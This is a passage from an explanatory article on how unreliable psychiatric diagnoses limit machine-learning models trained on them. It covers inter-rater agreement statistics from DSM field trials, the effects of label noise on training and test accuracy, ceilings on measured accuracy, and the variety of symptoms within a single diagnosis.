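| First clinician positive | 73 | 97 | 170 |
| First clinician negative | 97 | 733 | 830 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The two clinicians agree about 73 + 733 = 806 people, or 80.6%. Each gives a positive diagnosis to 17% of people. If they did so at random, both would say yes for 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9% of people and both would say no for 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9%, so they would agree about 71.8% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.31. Despite the 80.6% agreement, the second clinician confirms only 73 of the first one's 170 positive diagnoses.

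Cohen's kappa needs two raters who both assess every case. Krippendorff's alpha can handle many raters who each see only some of the cases, and it uses the same scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By Krippendorff's convention, 0.80 and above is acceptable, 0.67 to 0.80 is tentative, and anything lower is poor.

### A thousand doctors and nine written cases

For *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (2026), Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries, 15 in Europe and four in South America. Each doctor received two written cases, drawn at random from a set of nine, and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30 ICD-10 diagnoses. This produced 1,902 diagnoses. The researchers had written seven of the cases to meet the ICD-10 criteria for a particular disorder and adapted the other two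 from a published casebook. Senior psychiatrists independently reviewed the reference diagnoses for the new cases.

Alpha was 0.48, which is poor by Krippendorff's convention. Chance agreement was 13.1%, low because the doctors spread their answers over many diagnoses. Rearranging the formula gives the raw agreement:

*observed agreement* = 0.131 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.131) = 0.55.

Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time (55.3% by a direct count of matching pairs).

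The doctors chose the reference diagnosis in 66% of assessments, but the cases differed enormously. They did well on bipolar disorder (94%), obsessive-compulsive disorder or OCD (92%) and depression (88%). The other six cases went as follows:

| Reference diagnosis | Doctors who chose it | Most common other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, case 1 | 37% | OCD, 41% |
| Schizophrenia, case 2 | 43% | Personality disorder, 45% |
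| Schizophrenia, case 3 | 54% | Bipolar disorder, 25% |
| Schizotypal disorder (related to schizophrenia) | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder, 21% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 73% | Depressive disorder, 17% |
| Emotionally unstable personality disorder | 72% | Bipolar disorder, 13% |

The match averages 43% over the four schizophrenia-spectrum cases and 84% over the other five. The alpha of 0.48 therefore depends on the choice of cases, and a set with one schizophrenia case instead of three would probably have produced a higher alpha. The percentages imply that about 88% of pairs of doctors agreed on the bipolar case, but only about a third agreed on the first schizophrenia case.

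Experience made no significant difference to how far the doctors agreed, whether they were grouped by role or by years in practice. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for both residents and other doctors. When a paper says that "experienced psychiatrists" made its diagnoses, those diagnoses may be less reliable than the description suggests.

The errors also followed a pattern. In the first case many doctors seem to have fixed on the obsessions and given too little weight to the psychotic symptoms, although the ICD-10 ranks schizophrenia above OCD when a patient has both. A majority vote would not reliably correct errors like these, because they are not independent. In cases 1 and 2 the most popular answer was, narrowly, not the reference diagnosis, so a large panel could easily have voted for the wrong label. (Or the reference could be wrong. Boberg and colleagues call their reference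 diagnoses points of comparison, not a definitive truth.)

The survey used written cases rather than real patients, and it isn't obvious whether this raised or lowered agreement. Boberg and colleagues consider 0.48 close to an upper bound. Every doctor read the same information, which the researchers had judged sufficient for a diagnosis. The short list of options and the merging of related diagnoses made agreement easier, and doctors who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in diagnosis. But a doctor with a real patient can ask follow-up questions, and the survey did not instruct anyone to work through the ICD-10 criteria. The large share of schizophrenia cases also lowered the average, so 0.48 is probably too low for a dataset of typical bipolar patients.

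### From the 1960s to DSM-III

Psychiatrists reached about the same raw agreement before they had explicit criteria. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis 54% of the time, and 81% of the time when both psychiatrists were certain. The 54% is close to 55% partly by coincidence, because the patients, the list of diagnoses and the method were all different.

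A decade later, a joint American and British project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists did. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) used kappa to reanalyse the earlier studies. They regarded only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, and few diagnoses came close. They argued that reliability mattered because "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid".

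The DSM-III was the response. In the first phase of its trials, clinicians assessed 281 adults, and *DSM-III field trials* (1979) gives an overall kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews, excluding personality and developmental disorders. The table shows the figures Boberg and colleagues collected for individual diagnoses, including those from the 2013 DSM-5 trials.

| | Studies reanalysed in 1974 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
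|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 for bipolar I, 0.28 for depression |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalized anxiety |

The agreement figures in the table rise sharply with the DSM-III and then fall to their starting level or below, but they aren't directly comparable because the studies grouped diagnoses differently. The older studies put all mood disorders in one group, so a clinician who said "mania" and another who said "depression" counted as agreeing. The DSM-5 trials scored each disorder separately.

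### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports results from seven adult and four child psychiatry sites. Staff screened consecutive patients and sorted them by existing diagnosis or symptoms. They oversampled the rarer groups to get enough patients for a usable estimate, and weighted the results to match each clinic's real mix of patients. A computer program randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed as they normally would, then went through a computerized checklist of symptoms. The trials did not exclude patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms.

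These are the main results, from best to worst:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.72, 0.66 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| ADHD (children) | 0.61 | 0.71, 0.45 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.34 |
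| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Major depression (children) | 0.28 | 0.33, 0.23 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |

Clinicians' agreement on bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder differs more between sites than it does between most pairs of disorders. A developer who pools patients from several hospitals may therefore be mixing reliable and unreliable labels for the same diagnosis.

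Severity also affects how far clinicians agree. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a newly proposed diagnosis for persistently irritable children, had a kappa of 0.49 at the site that drew mostly on hospital inpatients, but only 0.06 and 0.11 at the two sites that saw mainly outpatients.

Regier and colleagues called kappas of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and anything lower "unacceptable". On this scale, agreement was good or very good for 14 of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough estimates. Only dementia would have met the 0.7 standard of the 1970s.

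Before the results were published, members of the DSM-5 task force wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable, according to Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* They justified these targets with reliability studies from other areas of medicine. A critic in Psychiatric Times called them "a drastic lowering of the bar" and a return to the days before the DSM-III.

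The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. Poor agreement in another field doesn't make a psychiatric label any more accurate, and a reader who sees "good reliability" in a paper's methods section should look for the number. But we can't tell from the new wording whether clinicians agreed less in 2013 than in 1979. To judge that, we need to compare how the two sets of trials measured agreement.

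### How study design changes kappa

Two clinicians tend to agree more when they see the same interview, because both hear the same answers. If they interview the patient separately, the patient may mention a past manic episode to only one of them, or only one may ask about it. The DSM-III trials used both methods with the same manual, and the overall kappa was 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. For personality and developmental disorders, the kappa was 0.61 for joint interviews and 0.54 for separate ones.

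About a third of the DSM-III patients were assessed jointly, according to Regier and colleagues, whereas the DSM-5 trials used only separate interviews. Psychiatric News, covering the trials in 2012, describes two more reasons to distrust older figures. Some earlier trials compared people who were clearly ill with people who clearly weren't, leaving out the ambiguous patients on whom clinicians make most of their errors. Some also used expert raters.

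When two clinicians interview a patient separately, the patient can get better or worse between the interviews. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* points out that patients may also remember the first interview and try to be consistent, or deliberately answer differently. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the patient. It still affects the labels, because a dataset normally records one clinician's conclusion from one occasion.

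Kappa also depends on prevalence, even when the clinicians' accuracy stays the same. If the two clinicians from the worked example saw patients at a specialist clinic where half have the disorder, their raw agreement would fall from 81% to 75%, but kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.49. If they screened a population where 2% have it, raw agreement would rise to 82%, but kappa would fall to 0.10. When nearly everyone is healthy, two clinicians who say "healthy" most of the time will often agree by chance, and even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives.

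This limits what a comparison between PTSD and a rarer disorder can show. At the two PTSD sites, both connected with veterans' hospitals, more than 40% of patients had PTSD, which would tend to raise its kappa. Rarity doesn't explain the poor result for depression, though. Between 19% and 37% of patients at the adult sites had it, and at those rates the invented clinicians would reach a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50, well above the real clinicians' 0.28. Rarity doesn't always mean low agreement, either. At the Toronto site, kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75, although only 4% of patients had it.

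### Defending the DSM-5 figures

Regier and colleagues argue reasonably that their low figures are more realistic than the old high ones. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) says the stratified sampling was meant to make the estimates precise. In the DSM-III trials, by contrast, many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and the published kappas had no confidence intervals. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, says the new trials were the first in the series to combine independent interviews, a computerized checklist, comparison across academic centres and a statistical plan fixed in advance.

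They also note that the criteria for major depression did not change between the DSM-IV and the DSM-5. For generalized anxiety, they scored the same patients under the old criteria and the proposed new ones, and kappa barely changed. So the new manual cannot have caused the drop for either disorder. They attribute the drop to the method and to the patients, most of whom had more than one disorder.

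Suppose a veteran has nightmares, low mood, constant worry and a drinking problem. One clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder. Another diagnoses only PTSD because she thinks it explains all the symptoms. They agree only on PTSD. This is roughly the pattern at the Houston site, where kappa was 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression. Many disagreements like this did not show up under the DSM-III because its rules let a more serious diagnosis rule out a lesser one.

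All this explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the DSM-III figure of 0.66 also came from separate interviews by clinicians using their usual methods. The samples behind that figure are too small, and the patients too different, to tell how much of the remaining gap is real.

For someone judging a dataset, it hardly matters whether psychiatrists have become worse at agreeing. The defence amounts to saying that kappa is about 0.28 for depression when ordinary clinicians interview ordinary patients once. Labels from hospital records come from much the same conditions, usually without the checklist or the training in the criteria. Regier and colleagues themselves suggest that for diagnoses with kappas below 0.6, a single assessment may not be enough. (A later section works out what a given kappa implies for the highest accuracy a model could show.)

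### Structured interviews

A structured interview removes one source of disagreement by having every clinician ask the same questions, and this usually improves agreement. For the current Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5), kappas have exceeded 0.70 for most diagnoses when two raters rated the same interview, and have been lower but still adequate when each interviewed the patient separately.

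The improvement isn't guaranteed, and it varies by disorder. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* reports kappas between 0.44 and 0.52 for three types of ADHD and for oppositional defiant disorder, in a subsample of 129 preschool children. The researchers derived each diagnosis by counting symptoms, so the raters' disagreements were about whether a parent's answers amounted to a symptom.

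In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (2020), Hoyer, Voss and colleagues describe a German study in which trained interviewers gave 60 people a fully standardized interview twice, about nine days apart. Hoyer and colleagues originally reported kappas ranging from 0.90 for PTSD down to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder, but they later published a correction to that passage, so the exact values are uncertain.

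### What to ask of a dataset

Suppose a paper on detecting depression from speech reports that its labels had a kappa of 0.85. If two raters scored the same recorded interviews, this shows that they apply the criteria in the same way. It doesn't show that another interviewer would have given the patient the same label a week later, which can only be tested by interviewing the patient again.

Readers also need to know who the raters were and whether they labelled the whole dataset. Two researchers who trained together may agree very well on a test batch of recordings, while a dozen clinicians at other hospitals supplied most of the labels. The kappa then doesn't measure how far those clinicians agree. Because agreement differed so much between the DSM-5 sites, a dataset from several hospitals needs a separate kappa for each.

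Kappa depends on the disorder and the comparison group. An average over all diagnoses can hide a low kappa for the disorder the model predicts. A high kappa for distinguishing depressed patients from healthy volunteers is weak evidence that clinicians can reliably distinguish depression from generalized anxiety, a task on which they agree much less. If the paper reports no kappa, the DSM-5 trial figure for the same disorder is a sensible starting point for labels from routine clinical interviews.

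Developers can measure agreement themselves by having a second clinician, who doesn't know the first diagnosis, interview a random sample of participants within a few days. They should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements, since kappa alone doesn't show the prevalence. The sample also has to be fairly large. The Houston site enrolled 264 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its depression kappa still ran from 0.13 to 0.36.

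## Calculating what label errors do to accuracy

Wrong labels in the training set can change what a network learns, and wrong labels in the test set change its score, however good the network is. A network that learns the right rule from noisy labels may therefore score poorly, while one that learns a clinic's mistakes may score very well if the test labels contain the same mistakes.

### Random errors in training labels

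The mildest kind of label noise is random: every label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, regardless of the diagnosis and the patient. Suppose that a share *p* of the people with a certain pattern of speech really have depression. The share with the label "depressed" is then

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

If 20% of labels are wrong, a true share of 80% becomes 68%, 30% becomes 38%, and 50% stays at 50%. Every other share moves towards 50% without crossing it. So a network that classifies people as depressed when its output is above 0.5 makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels, as long as it has enough data and fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

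Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the equivalent result for comparing models, which dates from 1988. If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, a model with a true error rate *r* has an error rate of *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*) against those labels. The best model still looks best, but the differences between models shrink. With 20% label errors, models that are wrong about 10% and 20% of people have apparent error rates of 26% and 32%, so telling them apart takes more patients. In Diochnos's guarantee, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2*e*)², so going from 10% to 40% label errors multiplies it by 16.

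Random label errors distort the network's predicted risks, even though they don't change its yes-or-no decisions. With 20% label errors, the ideal output for someone who certainly isn't depressed is 0.2, so a clinic that followed up everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would follow up every patient.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Clinicians rarely miss a disorder exactly as often as they wrongly diagnose it. The family doctors in the pooled studies of general practice missed 50% of the patients with depression and wrongly labelled 19% of the others. With those error rates, the share of people labelled depressed is

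0.19(1 − *p*) + 0.50*p* = 0.19 + 0.31*p*,

which reaches 0.5 only when *p* is 1. A network trained on these labels, with the usual threshold of 0.5, would call almost nobody depressed.

It would still rank patients in the right order, because its output rises with *p*. A developer who knew both error rates could correct the rule by lowering the threshold to 0.19 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.35. This correction works whenever the two error rates total less than 1.

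A single new threshold can't fix label errors that are more common in some groups of patients than in others. In an invented group of patients with both psychotic and mood symptoms, 40% have schizophrenia and 60% have a mood disorder. Clinicians recognise every case of schizophrenia, but they also give that label to 10% of the white patients with a mood disorder and 40% of the Black patients with one. The share labelled with schizophrenia is then 46% among white patients and 64% among Black patients. If the input reveals race, the network learns to give white and Black patients with identical symptoms different diagnoses.

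Real label errors follow patterns. *Identification of Predictors of Mood Disorder Misdiagnosis* compared the mood diagnoses that people with depressive symptoms reported with the results of a structured interview, and found a mismatch for 471 of 924 people (51%). A model given information about the participants predicted who had a mismatch with an AUC of 0.75. If the errors had been random, the AUC would have been about 0.5. The strongest predictors were severe depressive symptoms and an unstable self-image. Some mismatches may have come from errors in the interview or in what participants reported, but a network trained on those self-reports would have learned the pattern either way.

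Clinicians probably make more errors with borderline patients than with clear ones. This does not change the best rule if, for every kind of patient, errors are equally likely in both directions and stay below 50%, because the calculation for random errors then applies to each kind separately. Errors that favour one diagnosis can change the best rule.

### Memorising wrong labels

These results describe the best rule that a network could learn from plenty of data. A real network may have millions of weights but only a few hundred patients to learn from. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. If a photo of a harmless mole is labeled "melanoma", the network may use the lighting in that one photo to reproduce the wrong label. It then matches its training labels perfectly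 but does worse on new patients.

A developer can limit this by stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of people stops improving. Li and colleagues instead use the network's behaviour during training to find the wrong labels:

1. After each pass through the data, measure how uncertain the network is about each image.
2. Give that number a plus sign if the network's prediction matches the label and a minus sign if it doesn't.
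3. Add up the signed numbers over the whole of training. Mislabelled images tend to end up with strongly negative totals, because the network keeps disagreeing with their labels. Images that are correctly labelled but hard start out negative and recover.
4. Remove images whose total falls below a threshold, which comes from images deliberately given a meaningless label.

Li and colleagues tested this mainly by corrupting 10% to 50% of the labels in collections of skin, eye and prostate images. These images usually show enough to determine the correct label. With brain scans, as in the relabelling study described earlier, a network may keep disagreeing with a correct label only because the scan shows too little to determine it.

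### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach keeps every patient and changes the labels mathematically. Code a positive label as 1 and a negative one as 0, then replace each with

(*label* − *false positive rate*) / (*sensitivity* − *false positive rate*).

For the family doctors, a positive label becomes (1 − 0.19)/0.31, or 2.61, and a negative label becomes −0.61. These values have the right averages, though they look absurd as labels for one person. Half of the people with depression get 2.61 and half get −0.61, which averages to 1. Among people without it, 19% get 2.61 and 81% get −0.61, which averages to 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses these corrected labels to check a model's predicted risks, and the same principle works for training. The corrected labels vary much more than the original ones, so the developer needs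 more patients.

The correction assumes that the error rates are known and are the same for everyone with a given true diagnosis. Neither is usually true in psychiatry. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that the error rates also can't be worked out from the noisy labels alone. For example, if brain scans of people labelled depressed overlap heavily with those of people labelled healthy, it could be because depression has a distinctive appearance but clinicians often mislabel people, or because clinicians rarely mislabel people but most depressed brains look like anyone else's. Both explanations can produce exactly the same dataset.

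Choosing between equally good solutions requires a further assumption. Some methods rely on anchor points, examples that belong to one class with certainty. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a particular mathematical relationship between the classes. They also assume that among patients with the same true diagnosis, label errors don't depend on the patients' features. The earlier evidence on race and symptom severity counts against this second assumption.

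If three or more clinicians diagnose each patient, a developer can estimate each clinician's error rates from how often each combination of diagnoses occurs. Two clinicians can be enough if the patients come from two groups, with the disorder more common in one than the other. But the clinicians must make their errors independently, and their error rates must be the same in both groups. Hanada and Futami warn that neither a majority vote nor more patients will generally remove the bias.

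Even a perfect correction for label errors only works on average. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes patients as subject to a "lottery of mistakes". Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses a tenth of those cases. Only 1% of the labels are wrong, but any patient with a negative result could be mislabelled. The researchers propose generating many plausible corrected versions of the dataset, training a model on each, and identifying the people whose predictions are likely to be wrong across the versions. A clinic could then send those people to a clinician instead of relying on the model.

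### How test-label errors lower the score

Now suppose that training has gone well and the model gives the true diagnosis for a share *a* of people. The developer scores it against labels that are wrong at a rate *e*. With only two possible answers, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

*measured accuracy* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

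If a model is right about 90% of people and is scored against labels that are also right about 90% of them, its expected measured accuracy is 82%. This assumes two possible labels and independent errors, so the model matches the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Under the same assumptions, the highest expected accuracy is that of a perfect model, 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong.

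McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated how errors in the reference diagnoses affect a test's measured accuracy. A 5% error rate lowered measured sensitivity from 97% to 93% and specificity from 85% to 79%. At the same error rate, a regulator that required 99% sensitivity or specificity would reject a perfect test more than 99.999% of the time.

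They also had real data, from a trial of a blood test for sepsis with three expert clinicians judging each patient. The test's AUC was 0.89 among patients whose diagnosis all the experts and the hospital's own doctors agreed on, 0.85 among patients with a majority diagnosis, and 0.82 when every patient had to count as one or the other. Unclear patients could simply be harder for the blood test as well. But when McHugh and colleagues added label errors to the unanimous group at the rates they had estimated for the others, the AUC fell by about the same amounts. (Immunexpress, the company behind the test, employed some of the researchers, who therefore had a reason to blame the labels.)

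### From kappa to a ceiling

Developers seldom know *e*, but they may have a kappa. Suppose that half of the people have the disorder and that two raters each err independently at the rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Each gives a positive diagnosis half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Therefore

kappa = [(1 − *e*)² + *e*² − 0.5] / 0.5 = 1 − 4*e* + 4*e*² = (1 − 2*e*)².

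Solving for *e* gives (1 − √kappa)/2, so the ceiling is (1 + √kappa)/2. The table applies these formulas to figures from the DSM-5 field trials and the international survey with written cases. The results are only rough estimates, because the formulas assume two classes of equal size and none of the figures came from such a sample.

| Kappa | Source of the figure | Label error rate | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model with 90% true accuracy |
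|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Generalized anxiety, DSM-5 trials | 27.6% | 72% | 68% |
| 0.28 | Major depression, DSM-5 trials | 23.5% | 76% | 71% |
| 0.48 | Survey with written cases (alpha) | 15.4% | 85% | 78% |
| 0.67 | PTSD, DSM-5 trials | 9.1% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.78 | Dementia, DSM-5 trials | 5.8% | 94% | 85% |

A model that is right about depression nine times out of ten could score an accuracy of only 71% when tested against labels this unreliable. A mediocre model could get the same score with better labels, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

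Some researchers use a lower ceiling. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, give the formula kappa × *a* + (1 − kappa)/2, which limits a perfect model to 64% accuracy at a kappa of 0.28. The two raters would also agree 64% of the time. The formula counts every disagreement as a label error, even though one of the two raters must be right when they disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis.

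Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea that a model can't agree with raters more than they agree with each other. They simulated two raters who gave noisy answers, trained a simple model on 1,000 of the answers, and repeated this 100 times. The raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.16. The model's kappa with the raters was higher, at about 0.35 on average, because training canceled out much of their noise. Under the assumptions behind the table, a perfect model's kappa with the raters should be √0.16, or 0.40, so the simulated model came fairly close.

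In some simulations, the model lost its lead when the raters used information it lacked. Psychiatric clinicians usually have such information, because they hear the patient's history while the network gets a scan. Most psychiatric models should therefore fall well short of the ceiling, even with good methods.

The lower figure of 64% can be right, depending on how the errors are distributed among patients. Suppose that half of the patients are so clear that every clinician diagnoses them correctly, and the other half so unclear that clinicians can only guess at random. Two clinicians then agree about 75% of the patients, and kappa is 0.5. A perfect model would match all the labels in the clear half and half of those in the unclear half, or 75% overall. Schnack and Kahn's formula also gives 75%, while the table's formula gives 85%. Real disorders probably lie between this case and one in which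 all patients are equally hard to diagnose, so the ceiling for depression at a kappa of 0.28 is between 64% and 76%.

### The attenuation formula

The Matthews correlation is a measure of accuracy that makes this calculation easier. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the model's answer and the label:

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

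where *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and *FP* and *FN* the numbers of false ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the labels and 0 means none beyond chance. The invented model in the first section, with 15 true positives, 12 false positives, 5 false negatives and 68 true negatives, has a Matthews correlation of 0.54.

When the classes are equal and the errors go equally in both directions, the Matthews correlation is 2 × *accuracy* − 1. The formula for measured accuracy then becomes

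*measured correlation* = *true correlation* × (1 − 2*e*) = *true correlation* × √kappa.

Turned round, this is the attenuation formula, which psychologists have used for over a century to correct for unreliable tests:

*true correlation* = *measured correlation* / √*reliability*.

The formula takes the square root of reliability because reliability is the squared correlation between observed and true scores, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains. For the depression model that scored 71%, the measured correlation is 0.42. Dividing this by √0.28 gives about 0.8, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%.

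Scans and questionnaires have measurement errors too, and these shrink the measured differences between patients and healthy people further. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* gives equations in which the two effects multiply. A developer who wants to know how well the model would do in a clinic should correct only for the labels, because the clinic's scans will be just as noisy as the study's. (A later section applies the correction to scans of people with depression.)

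### When the ceiling is wrong

The calculation depends on raters making errors independently. Suppose that every clinician misdiagnoses the same 15% of patients, wrongly giving half of them the diagnosis and wrongly ruling it out in the other half, and diagnoses the rest correctly. Kappa is 1, so the table's formula puts the ceiling at 100%, but a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would score only 85% against the clinicians' labels. A model that reproduced the clinicians' mistakes would score 100%, although its true accuracy would be 85%. McHugh and colleagues call this reference bias and consider such inflated scores rare. Inflated scores may be less rare for neural networks, because developers train them to reproduce the reference labels, often using labels from the same clinicians who label the test data.

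*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on its true accuracy. The bound fails in the example of shared mistakes, so before relying on it, a reader needs some reason to believe that the model and the labels have different sources of error.

When a panel assigns the labels, an accuracy ceiling calculated from the kappa for single clinicians is too low. If three raters err independently and each is wrong 23.5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 14% of the time, which raises the ceiling for depression from 76% to 86%.

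Unequal classes cause a different problem, because kappa depends on prevalence. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of language models on psychiatric notes, two raters had a kappa of 0.59 but scored 0.87 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to unequal classes. At 10% prevalence, two clinicians like the invented one, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would have a kappa of 0.31, for which the table's formula gives a ceiling of 78%. But each would label 89% of people correctly, so a perfect model would score 89% against their labels.

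The attenuation formula works better for unequal classes, where it holds as long as the two raters have the same error rates and all errors are independent. The correlation between this clinician's labels and the truth is 0.56, which is the square root of 0.31, as the formula predicts. A study of a rare disorder should therefore report and correct the Matthews correlation instead of correcting its plain accuracy.

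If some patients recover between the two interviews, retest kappa makes the labels look less reliable than they are. A study that scans people on the day of their diagnosis therefore has a higher accuracy ceiling than retest kappa implies. If the scan comes a month after the diagnosis, however, recovery during that month does cause label errors.

### Scores above the ceiling

Suppose that a paper reports 92% accuracy for detecting depression, with labels from single, routine interviews. If those labels have a kappa near 0.28, a perfect model would score at most about 76%. The paper's model must then be matching many of the labels' errors, and it can only do that with information about how the labels came about. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a speech dataset, makes the same point about its own labels. Its researchers estimated that 97.1% of them were right and warned that a score much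 above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. (Their best model scored 86%, so the labels weren't what held it back.)

There may be an innocent explanation. If the study compared clearly ill patients with carefully screened volunteers, the right kappa could be 0.8 or more, with a ceiling of about 95%. Otherwise, these are the first things to check:

- Leakage between the training and test sets, such as two recordings of the same person, one in each.
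- Leakage of the diagnosis into the input, such as a clinical note that names the patient's antidepressant.
- Shortcuts, meaning differences between the groups that have nothing to do with the disorder, such as age, clinic or recording equipment.
- Chance. With brain scans, *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* got 61% on a full dataset of 1,868 people but up to 95% in samples of 20.

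Schnack and Kahn describe two shortcuts a model can use to tell patients from volunteers. If the patients are older, it can use normal brain ageing, and if they take medication, it can use the drugs' effects on the brain. In one schizophrenia study, the model was partly detecting the treatment. Half of the patients in the training sample took older antipsychotics, which affect a brain region called the striatum. Leaving that region out lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points in this sample but made almost no difference in a second sample, where only 8% of patients took those drugs.

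A score below the ceiling doesn't rule any of this out, because a model can reach 70% accuracy by using a shortcut as easily as by detecting signs of the disorder.

### What counts as the true diagnosis

All these formulas compare labels with a true diagnosis, but for most psychiatric disorders no test can establish one. The most workable definition of a true diagnosis is the one an assessor would reach by applying the manual's criteria with all the relevant facts. An error is then a specific mistake, such as missing a manic episode because nobody asked about it. If "true" instead means that the patient has some underlying disease, the error rate can't be calculated from kappa, because kappa measures reliability, not validity.

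Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, calls models trained on DSM labels "expert mimicry" systems and argues that their diagnoses can never be more valid or predictive than a clinician's. She is right that high accuracy does not validate the diagnostic category. But her claim is too strong if it means that a model can't apply the criteria better than the clinicians who labeled its training data. The simulations by Richie and colleagues show how a model can average out random errors, such as those a clinician makes on a bad day. The model can't average out errors that clinicians share, or improve the criteria.

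*Machine learning for psychiatry* (2020) suggests that perfect agreement with clinical labels may not be desirable, since psychiatric diagnoses are conventions for grouping symptoms. It recommends that clinicians re-examine people whose predicted diagnosis differs from their clinical label. If a model classifies a volunteer labelled healthy as depressed, for example, only a new assessment can show whether the first interview missed mild symptoms or the model is just bad.

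Aftab's point that some patients may have no single correct diagnosis applies to labelled data in general. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects to treating all disagreement between people who label data as noise, because some of it reflects several plausible answers. If 60% of competent, fully informed clinicians would diagnose a patient with depression and 40% with an anxiety disorder, calling the 40% wrong is a convention. A model scored against one randomly chosen clinician has at most a 60% chance of matching the label, which it achieves by always answering "depression". Researchers who keep every clinician's diagnosis can instead give a model credit for outputting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

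## Overlapping and mixed categories

Even if clinicians always agreed on each patient's diagnosis (a kappa of 1), the labels would still be difficult for a network to learn, because people with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms, and symptoms often overlap between diagnoses.

### 227 ways to meet the criteria

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Adding up the ways to choose five, six, seven, eight or nine symptoms gives

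126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256.

Of these sets, 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 contain only the seven non-core symptoms, and excluding them leaves 227. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020), in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity*, use the same formula to get 42 combinations for generalized anxiety disorder and 256 for borderline personality disorder.

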